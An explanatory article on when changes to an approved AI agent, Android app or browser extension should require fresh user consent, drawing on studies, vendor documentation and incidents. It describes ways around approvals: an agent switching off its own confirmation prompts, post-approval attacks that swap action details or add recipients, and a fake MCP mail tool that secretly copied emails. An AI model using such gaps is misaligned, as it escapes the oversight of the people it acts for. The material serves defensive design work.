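# When a Change to an Approved AI Capability Should Require Fresh Human Consent

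## What an approval covers and how later changes escape it

An approval is a person's recorded permission for software to do certain things. People give approvals when they install an app, add a browser extension, connect one online account to another, or let an AI agent work for them. An agent is an AI model together with the software, instructions, memory and tools that let it act on someone's behalf. Software keeps changing after a person approves it. Some kinds of change, called re-consent triggers, require the person to approve again (re-consent) before the software may continue or do more. Many other changes take effect without a new request for approval. Choosing the triggers is harder for agents than for ordinary programs because so many parts of an agent can change separately.

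Suppose an office worker lets an assistant read her Outlook mail and draft replies. A month later, without any action on her part, the assistant runs on a newer model, follows new instructions from her employer, and has a mail tool that can send messages as well as draft them.

Changes of all these kinds appear in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). On 6 March OpenAI introduced skills, reusable instructions that ChatGPT can apply automatically once an administrator switches them on. On 11 March it retired the GPT-5.1 models and moved existing conversations to newer ones. On 13 March the Google and Microsoft apps gained write actions, such as drafting mail in Outlook, which stayed off until administrators enabled them. On 8 April the Outlook app became able to send mail from a shared mailbox, and people who had already connected Outlook might have to reconnect. On 25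 June OpenAI announced a new memory that draws on past chats. In Enterprise workspaces it would come on by default after about two weeks of early access, unless an administrator opted out. Of these five changes, only the April one came with a warning that existing users might have to take action first.

### The parts of an agent

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, define what a person authorizes as a model plus its "harness", meaning the instructions, planning loop, memory, tools, skills and links to other agents that surround it. An approval that tracked only the model would miss the parts that select and carry out the actions. Two further items, the owner and the purpose, lie outside the software.

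- Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They determine how it reads a request and what it produces.
- The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's own words.
- Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. They set which actions are possible at all.
- Memory carries information from earlier sessions into later ones, and skills are saved procedures that the agent reuses.
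- The surrounding software passes the model's requests to the tools and enforces the limits, for instance by asking for confirmation or keeping a log.
- The owner is whoever controls the agent and receives the data it handles.
- The purpose is the job for which the person gave the approval.

Content can move from one of these parts to another. Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that saves untrusted output from a tool as a rule for future work, so that data becomes an instruction. They also note that the consequences of an approval can change while every component stays the same. When a coding agent finishes testing and starts publishing its work, it affects other people's systems for the first time, even though its model and tools haven't changed. The consequences of approving the mail assistant would also change if the employer began using it to look for complaints about staff.

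The surrounding software is a special case because the other limits depend on it. An agent that can switch off its own confirmation prompts is no longer covered by its approval, even if its tools and weights stay the same. Zhang and Zhang would therefore allow changes to the enforcement software only from outside the agent's authority.

### Four things an approval can be tied to

A system that stores an approval has to store a description of what the person approved, to compare with what is about to run. The description can be a name, a list of declared permissions, the exact content of the software, or the effects the software may have. Suppose the next version of the mail tool makes one small addition, an action that sends a finished draft.

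If an approval is tied to a name, the new version runs and can send. The system checks only that the software comes from the same source, usually by its publisher's digital signature. Apple's macOS works roughly this way. In a developer forum thread, *Why does my app lose Screen Recording permission after updating (adhoc signature)?*, a programmer asked why version 1.1.0 of an app had to request a permission the user had already given version 1.0.0. An Apple support engineer replied that macOS recognizes an app across updates by a stable signing identity. This app lacked one, so the system could not recognize the two versions as the same program. With a stable identity, the permission would have carried over, whatever the update contained.

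Whether a new capability triggers a fresh permission request depends on how broad the original permissions were. For Gmail, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) noted that ChatGPT requests a single permission, which Google describes as covering reading, composing and sending. A person who accepted it to get help with drafts has already granted sending, so Google has no reason to ask again when a new version can send. TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes ChatGPT sending messages from connected Gmail and Outlook accounts. Microsoft has separate permissions for changing the contents of a mailbox and for sending, so an approval that included only the former would force a new request. But OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists both among the permissions the Outlook app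 requests, and an organization that accepted the full list would not need to approve sending again.

If an approval is tied to a file's exact content, any changed version is blocked until someone approves it. The system stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, and any edit changes the fingerprint. Correcting a spelling mistake therefore requires fresh approval, just as adding a new power does. Microsoft's *Understanding AppLocker rule condition types* says that hash-based rules in AppLocker, the Windows feature that lets administrators control which programs run, must be updated at every release of the program. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording an agent's consent to another service's policies, extends the fingerprint to the agent's model identifier, tool list and settings, including its system prompt.

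If the approval names permitted effects, the assistant may read this mailbox and save drafts in it but may not send anything. The updated tool can keep drafting, and the system intervenes when the agent first tries to send. This approach comes closest to what the office worker thought she was agreeing to, but it is also the hardest to build. Zhang and Zhang can prove that an agent stays within its permitted effects only by assuming that every relevant action passes through a monitor the agent cannot alter, and that the monitor's description of an action covers everything the action does.

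Postmark, an email delivery company, warned users about a fake package called "postmark-mcp", which impersonated its tool for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which agents find and call tools run by others. The fake package built up trust over 15 versions, then version 1.0.16 added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Because a mail tool already needs permission to send email, its declared permissions could have stayed the same. Checking the package's hash would have flagged the malicious version, but also each harmless version before it.

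| Approval tied to | Spelling mistake corrected | Sending added to a drafting tool | Hidden copies added to a sending tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Declared permissions | Continues | Continues if the permission already covers sending; otherwise asks | Continues |
| Exact content | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Permitted effects | Continues | Drafting continues; asks before sending | Blocks the copies if the approval limits recipients |

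The last cell is conditional because an approval for "sending mail" that doesn't mention recipients would let the hidden copies through. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested how much such detail matters, using scripted attacks and a simulated approver. Four of the attacks came after the approval: swapping the details of the approved action, reusing a spent approval, extending an approval to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. When the approval named no particular action, all four succeeded in every one of 20 trials. ASU, a design that ties the approval to the action's effect, stopped all four. Other designs of that type still let through a fifth of the messages to new recipients. The new recipient appeared on an ordinary prompt, and the simulated approver overlooked it at a rate the experimenters had assumed.

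Asking again after a change cannot fix an approval that was too vague when the person gave it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had published and fixed. In 5 of them, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script. In the other 12, nothing had changed since the approval, which had never covered what the agent did. Better re-consent triggers would have helped with only the first 5, though 17 flaws from three products are little evidence of how common either problem is.

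### Missed triggers and needless prompts

A system that decides when to ask for consent again can make two errors. It can let through a change that the approval did not cover (a missed trigger), or it can interrupt the person over a change that does not affect what they agreed to (a needless prompt).

Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined approvals for deployment, the step that puts new software into service, in the history of 20 public software projects. A reviewer approves one file containing the commands to run, but other files read during the run determine what those commands do. In one project, changing a single line in one of those other files lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, while the approved file stayed unchanged.

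The projects' histories held 5,251 commits (recorded sets of edits), of which 542 changed at least one file that the run reads. An approval tied to the approved file alone would have lapsed 246 times and missed the other 296 relevant commits, or 54.6 percent. An approval tied to every file the run reads would have lapsed 542 times, about once in ten commits, and missed none. An approval tied to the whole project would also have missed none, but it would have lapsed at every commit, including the 4,709 that changed nothing the run reads. Standing permissions that match only the text of a command never lapse when a file changes, so they would have missed all 542.

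The 54.6 percent figure is rough. Three projects supplied 203 of the 296 missed commits, and leaving out the largest contributor lowers the share to 43.6 percent. Hossen also counts any change to a relevant file, so the 542 commits presumably include corrected comments and other edits that no reviewer would care about. Even the middle option would produce some needless prompts.

This trade-off arises because it is hard to know which files a run will read. Hossen calls an approval "sound" if it covers every file the run reads and "exact" if it covers nothing else. With perfect knowledge of those files, a system could achieve both, so it would neither miss a change to a relevant file nor ask about a change to an irrelevant one. But of the 30 candidate lists of files Hossen started with, 12 had to be corrected and another 10 were excluded, mostly because the list could not be completed. Two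 commercial coding agents produced five different lists in 16 attempts at the same deployment, and two of those attempts left out every file that described what the deployment would create. A system without a reliable list has to use a stand-in, such as one file or a whole folder. A wider stand-in catches more of the changes that matter but also interrupts the person more often over changes that don't.

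Needless prompts also do harm because people who see too many stop reading them. Even a well-timed request can then get an approval that nobody considered. Makers of agents have tried to avoid this by letting software decide. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that commercial agents tend to offer AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users cannot always control those guardrails. Guardrails remove the interruptions, but they can also remove the person's say over which changes matter.

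### Four responses to a change

Whether a change matters and who should deal with it are separate questions. Notice, re-testing by the operator, review by an administrator or regulator, and fresh consent from the person affected are all called "keeping people in control", but they give the decision to different people.

Notice informs people without requiring a response. For example, OpenAI announced in March that GPT-5.1 was gone, and its conversations moved to newer models whether or not anyone read the announcement. Advance notice gives people time to leave or change a setting, but notice afterward can come too late because some effects are permanent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that shares a user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, leaving the first restaurant with the address.

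In re-testing, the operator runs the changed system through its tasks again to see whether it still behaves acceptably. Zhang and Zhang recommend something close to this when the model or the instructions change, and explicitly advise against a new dialog after every such update. This makes sense for a model swap, because the office worker cannot tell from a dialog box whether the new model is more vulnerable to malicious emails, and a competent tester might find out. But testing cannot show whether she is willing to have her mail used for something new.

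In a review, someone with authority over the system, such as a company administrator or a public regulator, makes the decision. ChatGPT's Outlook app has two layers of review. An administrator of Microsoft Entra, the service that manages an organization's accounts and access, approves the permissions, and a ChatGPT administrator separately enables the actions. The ChatGPT administrator can also choose in advance whether to enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. An administrator who chooses to enable all of them accepts actions that do not exist yet, and no one has to review those actions when they are added.

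Fresh consent comes from the person whose mailbox, data or money is at stake. The closest thing to it in ChatGPT is reconnecting an account, when the user may have to authorize newly requested permissions. However, OpenAI says on its help page for Google apps that existing connections remain in place when new permissions are introduced, although users may have to reconnect to use a newly enabled action. ChatGPT can also ask for approval before individual actions. In June, OpenAI replaced an earlier consent setting with a control that lets administrators choose when ChatGPT asks. By default, it asks before actions that may have significant outside effects, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Approving a single message this way does not establish that the user accepts the changed assistant as a whole.

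Some laws specify when notice is enough and when fresh consent is required. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), consent that people gave before India's data protection act took effect remains valid if the organization gives them the required notice as soon as reasonably practicable. Using their data for a new purpose, including training a model, requires fresh consent unless the act specifically permits that use without it.

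## Mobile apps: asking when a permission is first used

Every app for Android, Google's phone operating system, includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the app may request. Android grants low-risk permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, without asking the user. It needs the user's agreement for "dangerous" permissions, which give access to private data or sensitive functions such as the camera and text messages. Google has twice changed the rules for obtaining that agreement, and both changes affected what happens when an update adds permissions.

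### From installation to first use

In Android 5.1 and earlier, users approved dangerous permissions when they installed an app, according to the Android Open Source Project. They had to accept the whole list or do without the app. An update that requested another dangerous permission would not install until the user accepted that permission.

*Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) describes how users and developers adapted to this rule. Some users accepted without considering the consequences, while others refused and stayed on old versions, which developers then had to support. The strict re-consent trigger also made the original approvals broader, because developers began requesting permissions that their first release did not need so that later releases could use them without interrupting users.

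In 2014 Google Play, the main Android app store, began sorting permissions into groups. On a support page quoted by Threatpost, Google told people with automatic updates that they "won't need to review or accept these permissions" if an update stayed within a group they had already accepted. SC Magazine described a test in which a Reddit user published an app and then added the ability to make calls and send text messages through an update, which went through without a prompt. SecurityWeek reported security experts' warnings that automatic updates had become riskier.

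Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved permission requests to the moment of use. An app now has to ask while it is running, and a user who refuses can keep the app without the feature that needs the permission. Google's *Permissions on Android* advises developers to wait for a relevant action, such as requesting the microphone only after the user presses the button to send an audio message. Permission groups remained, so an app that already held one permission in a group received a second without a dialog. People who upgraded from Android 5 kept their existing approvals but could now withdraw them.

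| Rules | New permission outside the accepted groups | New permission inside an accepted group | New code using a permission already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Android rules | Asks before updating | Asks before updating | Continues |
| Google Play from 2014, with automatic updates | Asks before updating | Continues | Continues |
| Android 6.0 onward | Asks at first use | Continues | Continues |

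### What a group approval covers now

*Android permissions for system developers*, a guide for people who build Android itself, confirms that the system grants a second permission in a group "without user interaction". The guide's reason is that there are too many permissions for people to manage individually.

Permissions in the same group can carry very different risks. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) gives the example of an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes. A later update can add permission to send messages, and an attacker who took over the app could then run up charges by texting premium-rate numbers.

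Akanji and colleagues tested the rule on Android 16. For each of nine permission groups, they installed a test app with one permission, approved it, and then installed an update that requested another permission from the same group. Android granted the second permission in all nine cases, without showing a dialog or notification. An app approved for photos could gain access to videos this way. A user who noticed could not withdraw access to videos alone, because the settings screen has a single switch for both.

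Google also warns developers that permissions can change groups without notice. A user's approval from last year can therefore come to cover more or less than it did, even if neither the user nor the developer has done anything.

Some of these changes have made approvals narrower. In 2018 Android 9 moved the call history out of the phone permission group. Until then, an app with permission to check whether a call was coming in could add permission to read the list of past calls. Android 10 introduced a separate permission for using location in the background, which ordinary location access had previously covered.

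Akanji and colleagues found that additions within the text-message and call-history groups fell by 80 percent between 2017 and 2020. The new grouping was probably only part of the cause, because Google Play had also restricted those permissions, mostly to apps the user had chosen as the default for calls or messages.

Users get only a general warning about additions within a group. When Google restored the list of permissions to Play's app pages in 2022, it included a note that updates "may automatically add additional capabilities within each group", according to 9to5Google's *Google Play restores the app permissions list*. Company administrators have had more control. Under Google's 2024 instructions, they had to accept an app's new permissions before employees could download the update. Developers must also submit a revised declaration for Google's review when an app that needs one requests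 more permissions.

### How often updates add permissions

Apps have tended to accumulate permissions. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) traced 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions over at least three years and counted 857 added permissions and 183 removed ones. Of the increases, 66.11 percent included at least one dangerous permission. Changes to Android itself accounted for only 19 of the 1,040 additions and removals, so developers chose nearly all of them. Because the sampled apps were popular and regularly updated, they may have added permissions faster than ordinary apps.

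Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, studied the whole store over 20 months. About 25,000 of its more than 1.6 million apps, or under 2 percent, requested additional dangerous permissions every three months.

Calciati and colleagues measured how many added permissions would be granted without a prompt under the Android 6 rules, which neither of the other two studies did. They compared successive app releases in a collection of 2,865,553 and counted a permission as automatically granted if the previous release already had another from the same group. About 17 percent of apps from ApkPure, an independent app store, gained at least one permission this way, compared with about 7 percent in AndroZoo, a research archive.

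Many of these additions gave the app no new access. Of the 2,135 ApkPure apps that Calciati and colleagues flagged, 1,322 had requested permission to read storage when they already had permission to write to it, which includes reading. Other additions let apps collect private data. A quiz game meant to teach children good manners requested access to the phone's list of accounts in one version. Two days later, a new version added access to contacts, and the app uploaded the whole contact list to a server. Calciati and colleagues found code that used at least 56 percent of the automatically granted permissions. They inspected only the most suspicious apps by hand, so their study doesn't establish how common cases like the quiz game are.

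Akanji and colleagues repeated the measurement on a much larger AndroZoo collection covering 2013 to 2025. Of 2,244,575 apps with more than one version, 381,026 (17.0 percent) had added a permission within a group they already used. The match with the earlier 17 percent is partly a coincidence, since that figure came from a different store and the earlier AndroZoo figure was 7 percent. Some of the new total may also be spurious:

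- The collection begins two years before Android 6, when some of these additions would still have led to a prompt.
- For 22.77 percent of the apps, the two versions compared came from different stores and may have been regional variants rather than an update that anyone received.
- The method counts any new permission in a group already present, so it probably includes redundant requests for storage.

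The practice may have become less common. Akanji and colleagues report a peak of about 22,000 apps in 2016 and between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024, though the apps that still did it added more permissions each. These are counts rather than shares, so they also depend on how many apps AndroZoo collected each year. The counts are also incomplete, because even 13 years at the peak level would give 286,000 apps, not 381,026.

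Most of the apps that gained permissions this way were not malicious. Antivirus programs had flagged 1.63 percent of them, compared with 1.29 percent of all the apps with several versions. The difference nearly disappeared when Akanji and colleagues compared apps with similar numbers of permissions, except among apps with 24 or more, where flagged apps were about twice as likely to have gained permissions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (Alkinoon, Dang and colleagues, 2025) found that malicious apps increasingly request fewer permissions to avoid detection, while legitimate apps request more. A prompt for every added permission would therefore mostly interrupt people over legitimate apps. It would have to be justified by the change in the app's powers, since an added permission is weak evidence of the developer's intentions.

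An app can tell users about these additions without sending many messages. Akanji and colleagues built one that compares permissions before and after each update and notifies the user of any new permission in a group the user has already accepted. On one phone with 214 apps, it sent 23 notifications in 96 days, about one every four days. They estimate that a person with 80 apps would receive about 1.5 a week if every app added one permission a year. The notification arrives after Android has granted the permission, and a user who objects has to withdraw the whole group. A trial on one phone also can't show whether people would keep reading the notifications.

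### Approvals that run out

Some Android approvals end even though the app has not changed. Since Android 11, requests for location, the microphone or the camera have included the option "Only this time". If the user chooses it, access lasts while the app is on screen and for a short period afterward, according to Google's *Request runtime permissions*. Android asks again the next time the user opens the app and a feature needs that access.

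Android also withdraws sensitive permissions from apps that nobody has used for a few months. PhoneArena's *Google releases the auto-permission reset feature to older phones* reported that Google later extended this to phones running Android 6 to 10, with a three-month limit. Someone who returns to a forgotten app has to approve its permissions again, possibly after many updates. But an app opened every day keeps its permissions however much it changes, and its updates are the ones most likely to affect the person using it.

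Apple's iOS also shows the permission prompt at first use, but it requires developers to write a short explanation, such as "to show nearby restaurants", which appears in the prompt. Android's dialog doesn't include a reason, so Google advises developers to explain the request separately. If an update changes the explanation, iOS does not show the prompt again.

Since 2019, iOS has also shown occasional reminders when an app uses location in the background. Each reminder includes a map of where the app recorded the user's location, and lets the user keep allowing background access or limit access to when the app is open. These reminders reach people who use an app regularly, whom Android's reset does not help. They also show how the app has been using its permission, which an ordinary prompt cannot.

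### Changes that cause no prompt

Android's prompts depend on permissions, so an update that needs no new ones can change anything else about the app without a prompt, most commonly by adding code. *What did Really Change with the new Release of the App* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2018) examined 235 apps with at least 50 releases each. Most of the code that relied on dangerous permissions was added in releases after the one that first requested the permission. The old habit of requesting permissions early may explain some of this. Even so, most of the uses that users' approvals came to cover did not exist when the app first asked.

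An update can also add a library, ready-made code from another company, often for advertising or measuring how people use the app. The library can use any permission the app already has. The user sees a prompt only if the library needs a permission outside the groups already accepted, and the prompt names the app rather than the library's maker.

Libraries can also pass data between apps. Developers can define custom permissions that let other apps read their app's data, and by default Android grants these to any app that requests them. Akanji and colleagues found 307 pairs of apps from different developers in which one app's code read from the other's data store in this way. They located the responsible code in 273 pairs, and in 253 of those at least some of it belonged to a library. They tested 39 of these connections on Android 16, using an app that had no dangerous permissions. All 39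 returned data, including contacts, login credentials and, in one case, medical records. A person who lets one app read her contacts may therefore be sharing them with a second app that never asked her for access.

A change of owner causes no prompt either, as long as the buyer also receives the key that signs the app's updates.

Android also cannot observe what a company does with data on its own servers. If the maker of an app for runners starts using stored routes to target advertisements, nothing changes on the phone, so Android does not show a new permission request. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, a policy for apps on Google Play, requires developers to obtain users' agreement before using such data for a new purpose, and some laws impose similar duties. Compliance depends on the developer recognizing that the purpose is new.

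The same policy prohibits apps from using Android's accessibility functions, which let software read the screen and press buttons, to plan and carry out actions autonomously. An update could add such an agent to an app that already has accessibility access. That would break Google's rules, but Android would not ask the user for permission again.

### Whether the first use gives enough context

Supporters of first-use prompts argue that people judge a request better when they can see what it is for. *Android permissions for system developers* gives the example of someone who presses a button to find the nearest cash machine and then sees a request for location. It says the prompts are "not meant to be user-choices" but confirmations of something the person already wants. A prompt at installation can't confirm this because the person has not yet tried the app.

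Google's advice to developers says that users are more likely to allow a permission they expect. Higher acceptance does not establish that people make better decisions when asked at first use, since a developer could also raise acceptance by choosing a persuasive moment.

Another weakness of first-use prompts is that the approval outlasts the situation in which the person gave it. The person looking for a cash machine has also allowed a later release to record which shops she visits while the app is open. In a similar case, Calciati and colleagues (2020) found that at least 12 percent of the apps they tested sent out the user's exact location after obtaining that permission automatically. These included a news app and a currency calculator, neither of which needed more than an approximate location. Their privacy policies disclosed the collection, but Android had not asked users about the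 more precise data.

Asking at every use would restore the context but produce far more prompts. Another approach is to limit what a permission allows. Android generally lets an app use the microphone and camera only while the app is on screen, and this applies to new code as well as old. But a similar limit on location can't allow finding a cash machine and block tracking shop visits if both happen while the app is open.

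Google has also begun to replace some broad permissions with narrower choices. Under a policy scheduled for 28 October 2026, Google Play apps that don't need broad access to contacts must use a picker, in which the user selects the contacts to share. A later release of the app can still misuse the contacts already shared, but it can't read the others unless the user selects them or approves wider access.

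## Browser extensions: switching off an update that asks for more

Browser extensions are small programs that add functions to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or filling in passwords. Like Android apps, they list their permissions in a manifest and usually update automatically. When an update requires more access, Google's Chrome browser switches off the whole extension until the user accepts, which is a stronger response than Android's. But this happens only if the update adds to the text of Chrome's permission warnings. Any other update goes through without a prompt, no matter what it changes.

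### How Chrome compares two versions

Most permissions have a warning, such as "Read and change your bookmarks", which Chrome shows when someone installs the extension. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a technical document from the open-source project behind Chrome, explains how Chrome uses these warnings to check an update:

1. Chrome reads the permissions that the new version requires. It ignores optional ones, which the extension has to request separately.
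2. It looks up every permission the user has ever granted to this extension and has not revoked.
3. It works out the warnings for both sets, leaving out permissions that have none and merging narrower permissions into wider ones that include them.
4. If the new version adds no warning, it runs without a prompt. Otherwise Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and switch it back on.

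In *Chrome is disabling the extension after update*, Mishra (2017) asked Chrome's developers whether this was normal. Devlin Cronin replied that it was, and that disabling the extension stops it from silently increasing its permissions.

Suppose version 1 of an extension searches a person's browsing history and works on all google.com sites, and version 2 adds five permissions. The quoted warnings come from Google's published list for developers.

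| Permission | Version 1 | Version 2 | Its own warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `history` | Yes | Yes | "Read and change your browsing history on all signed-in devices" | Already accepted |
| All google.com sites | Yes | Yes | Access to data on those sites | Already accepted |
| `storage` | No | Yes | None | No prompt |
| `topSites` | No | Yes | "Read a list of your most frequently visited websites" | No prompt: merged into `history` |
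| maps.google.com | No | Yes | Access to data on that site | No prompt: merged into google.com |
| `cookies` | No | Yes | None | No prompt |
| `bookmarks` | No | Yes | "Read and change your bookmarks" | Chrome disables the extension |

Chrome disables version 2 only because it adds `bookmarks`. The other four additions alone would take effect without a prompt. Three of them matter little because `storage` lets the extension keep its own data, and the other two, the most visited sites and Google Maps, fall under access the user has already allowed. The fourth, `cookies`, is more serious because, combined with access to google.com, it lets the extension read the cookies that keep a person signed in there. The original warning about data on those sites arguably covered this, though a user may not have understood it that way.

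Chrome merges warnings so that people see as few as possible. An extension with broad approval can therefore add narrower permissions without a new warning. For example, an extension with access to all websites can add the `tabs` permission without showing the usual warning, "Read your browsing history", according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. When Lobanov (2025) asked in *Extension new permissions* whether every new permission causes a prompt, Google's Oliver Dunk answered that Chrome shows none if the user has already consented to something wider.

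Chrome keeps a user's earlier approvals, even for permissions that the current version doesn't use. If version 1 requires a permission, version 2 drops it, and version 3 restores it, people who installed version 1 see no prompt. Chrome disables version 3 only for those who first installed version 2.

A developer can avoid the shutdown by making a new permission optional. The extension then requests it while running, in response to a user action such as a click, and Chrome asks the user only if the request would add a warning. An extension that gives up an optional permission can later take it back without another prompt. The `activeTab` permission, by contrast, gives an extension access to the page the user is on without a warning, and Chrome withdraws that access when the user closes the tab or leaves the page.

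Chrome sometimes disables an extension needlessly because it syncs the approved version number between a person's devices, but not the permissions. If a second computer installs a later version than the one the user approved on the first, Chrome can't determine whether that version requires more permissions, so it disables the extension even if the permissions are identical.

### Why Firefox keeps the old version running

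Mozilla's Firefox asks the user before installing an extension update that needs more permissions. If the user declines, the previous version keeps working, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. This is close to Android's original rule. Like Chrome, Firefox has no message for some permissions, including `cookies`.

Mozilla's developers considered disabling extensions as Chrome does. Swan, in *Display permission prompt for webextensions background updates*, objected that people use extensions to protect their privacy and would be upset if one were switched off without their consent. Markus Jaritz, a designer, replied that keeping old versions would leave many people with outdated software, and that disabling would also filter out extensions people didn't care about enough to click once. Others sided with Swan, and one called an older version "the lesser of two evils".

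A Firefox user who refuses the new permissions loses only the update, although that update may include a security fix. A Chrome user who refuses them loses the whole extension, even the version they had already agreed to, and so has a stronger reason to accept.

The same discussion, which ran into January 2017, also covered how often to ask users for approval. Firefox checked for updates every 24 hours by default, and the first design repeated the request at each check. A reviewer warned that people would learn to ignore a daily badge and then miss the next extension's request. A designer answered that a refusal should last until the extension's next version, and Swan opened a separate task to make that change. Mozilla acknowledged in *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) that repeated prompts could still overwhelm users. It now advises developers to request permissions when a feature first needs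 them.

A browser that compares old and new permissions poorly can penalize a developer for reducing access. In *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, Palant (2017) describes replacing an extension's access to all websites with access to about 200, nearly all of them Google's. A test version of Firefox asked users to approve the change as though it were an increase. The prompt named three sites belonging to Yandex, a Russian search engine, and mentioned 197 others. One user left a review telling the developers to reread the name of their extension, which was meant for Google searches. Palant considered restoring access to all websites to avoid more prompts with later updates.

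### An update that lost 50,000 users

Chrome's rule can cause developers to lose users. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update to an extension for watching videos with other people. Its companion website needed to open two pop-up windows, and Chrome blocked one of them. The permission that solved the problem carried a warning that the extension could control websites' access to features including location, the microphone and the camera. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to accept the new permission.

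The extension lost about 50,000 users within a few days, as many as it would normally lose in ten weeks at its usual rate of around 700 uninstalls a day. Maddock made the permission optional, but the losses continued during the 12 hours Google took to review the correction.

The prompt clearly changed what happened to the extension. The prompt was rare and interrupted the software, and the extension stayed off unless the user acted. People may react differently to prompts they see every week, and laboratory experiments can test this better than one developer's statistics can.

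We can't tell from the figure how many people read the warning. Because Chrome treats inaction as refusal, the 50,000 may include people who considered the request and rejected it, meant to deal with it later, or had forgotten the extension was there. Maddock thinks most of the lost users had not used it for some time.

Refusing was reasonable given what users knew, as Maddock accepts, but the case does not show that the people who refused judged well. Maddock needed only the pop-ups and considered that use harmless, but Chrome offered no narrower permission. Users could not tell a harmless request from a dangerous one, because both would have produced the same warning. Developers had to give the Chrome Web Store, Google's shop for extensions, a written reason for each permission, but Chrome did not show those reasons to users.

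### The incentive to ask for everything at the start

Palant (2016) says in *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* that a significant percentage of users never re-approve an extension that Chrome has disabled. Developers therefore have to choose between losing users and limiting new features to the permissions they already hold. They can avoid this choice by requesting more permissions than they need in the first version, as Android developers did under the original update rule.

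Requests for broad access are also easy to justify. A password manager has to fill in forms on any website, and an ad blocker has to change pages wherever advertisements appear. Palant found that few extensions in Chrome's store lacked the warning that they can read and change all the user's data on websites, and that many users had learned to ignore it. Once users accept it, much of what a later version might add won't trigger another prompt.

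Google's *Program Policies* forbid developers to "future proof" an extension by requesting permissions for features that do not exist yet. Google also advises developers that people are more likely to install an extension with few warnings, which gives developers some reason to request few permissions at first. But the ban is hard to apply if a developer adds a minor feature that uses a broad permission. It also has no effect on extensions that need access to every website from the first day, and the approvals for these extensions cover the most later changes.

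### New code and new owners

A user's approval remains in force even if someone else takes control of the extension. On 24 December 2024, an attacker phished a store login from an employee of Cyberhaven, which makes software to prevent data leaks. The attacker then published a malicious version of the company's extension. According to Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025), investigators hired by the company found that the added code could reach user data through the extension's permissions.

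Cyberhaven detected the malicious version late on 25 December and removed it within an hour. By then, Chrome's automatic updates had been delivering it for most of a day. TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords* reports that the code was active for about 25 hours. Investigators identified more than 30 other extensions, with over 2.6 million users in total, that the same campaign may have compromised. Several were AI assistants, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions*.

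An attacker can also buy an extension. QuickLens, a tool for searching images on the screen, had about 7,000 users. Its developer offered it for sale in October 2025, two days after publishing it (The Hacker News, 2026). Google's store listed a new owner on 1 February 2026. An update on 17 February kept the original function but removed security protections from the websites people visited and ran code from an outside server. ShotBird, a screenshot tool with 800 users and the same original developer, also got a new owner. Its new version showed fake Chrome update notices that led to software that could steal passwords and card details. The store had given both extensions a "Featured" badge.

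The QuickLens update did change the manifest. HEAL Security says it added two permissions and that most users saw an ordinary permission prompt. But neither permission has a warning in Google's list, so they should not have triggered a prompt on their own. If the list is right, the update could add both permissions without requiring fresh consent.

Krebs on Security (2020) described an earlier sale of this kind. Page Ruler, a measuring tool with some 400,000 downloads, remained in Chrome's store after its developer sold it and several users blamed it for spreading malicious code. In August 2026, *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads* (Zanki, 2026) reported the security company Socket's findings about a larger campaign. According to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026), the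 criminals had developed 14 of the extensions and bought the other five. The extensions at first did what they advertised, but later updates made them harmful. The most popular had 70,000 users on Chrome and 10,000 on Microsoft Edge.

An extension's behavior sometimes changes more than once. Google removed an extension called "AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI" in January 2026 for stealing people's conversations with AI models. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* says the extension's maker admitted wrongdoing and released a clean version, then issued another unwelcome update two weeks later. The version Netskope analyzed in July no longer stole conversations, but it opened an advertising link every time the extension updated.

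Even an approval tied to an extension's exact content would not have covered everything QuickLens did, because its harmful code arrived from the server while the extension was running and never appeared in the extension's own files. Tools that AI agents call over a network can change in a similar way.

### Telling users about a sale

Mozilla lets an extension's owner transfer it without contacting the company. According to Mozilla's *Add-on ownership*, the new owner needs only an account with a confirmed email address. Some extensions received harmful updates after changing owners, so jorgev asked for a way to track transfers in *Add-on ownership changes need to be indicated to reviewers / admins*. Mozilla's developers agreed to record each transfer in the log that reviewers see and to email the old and new owners, but the plan did not include telling users.

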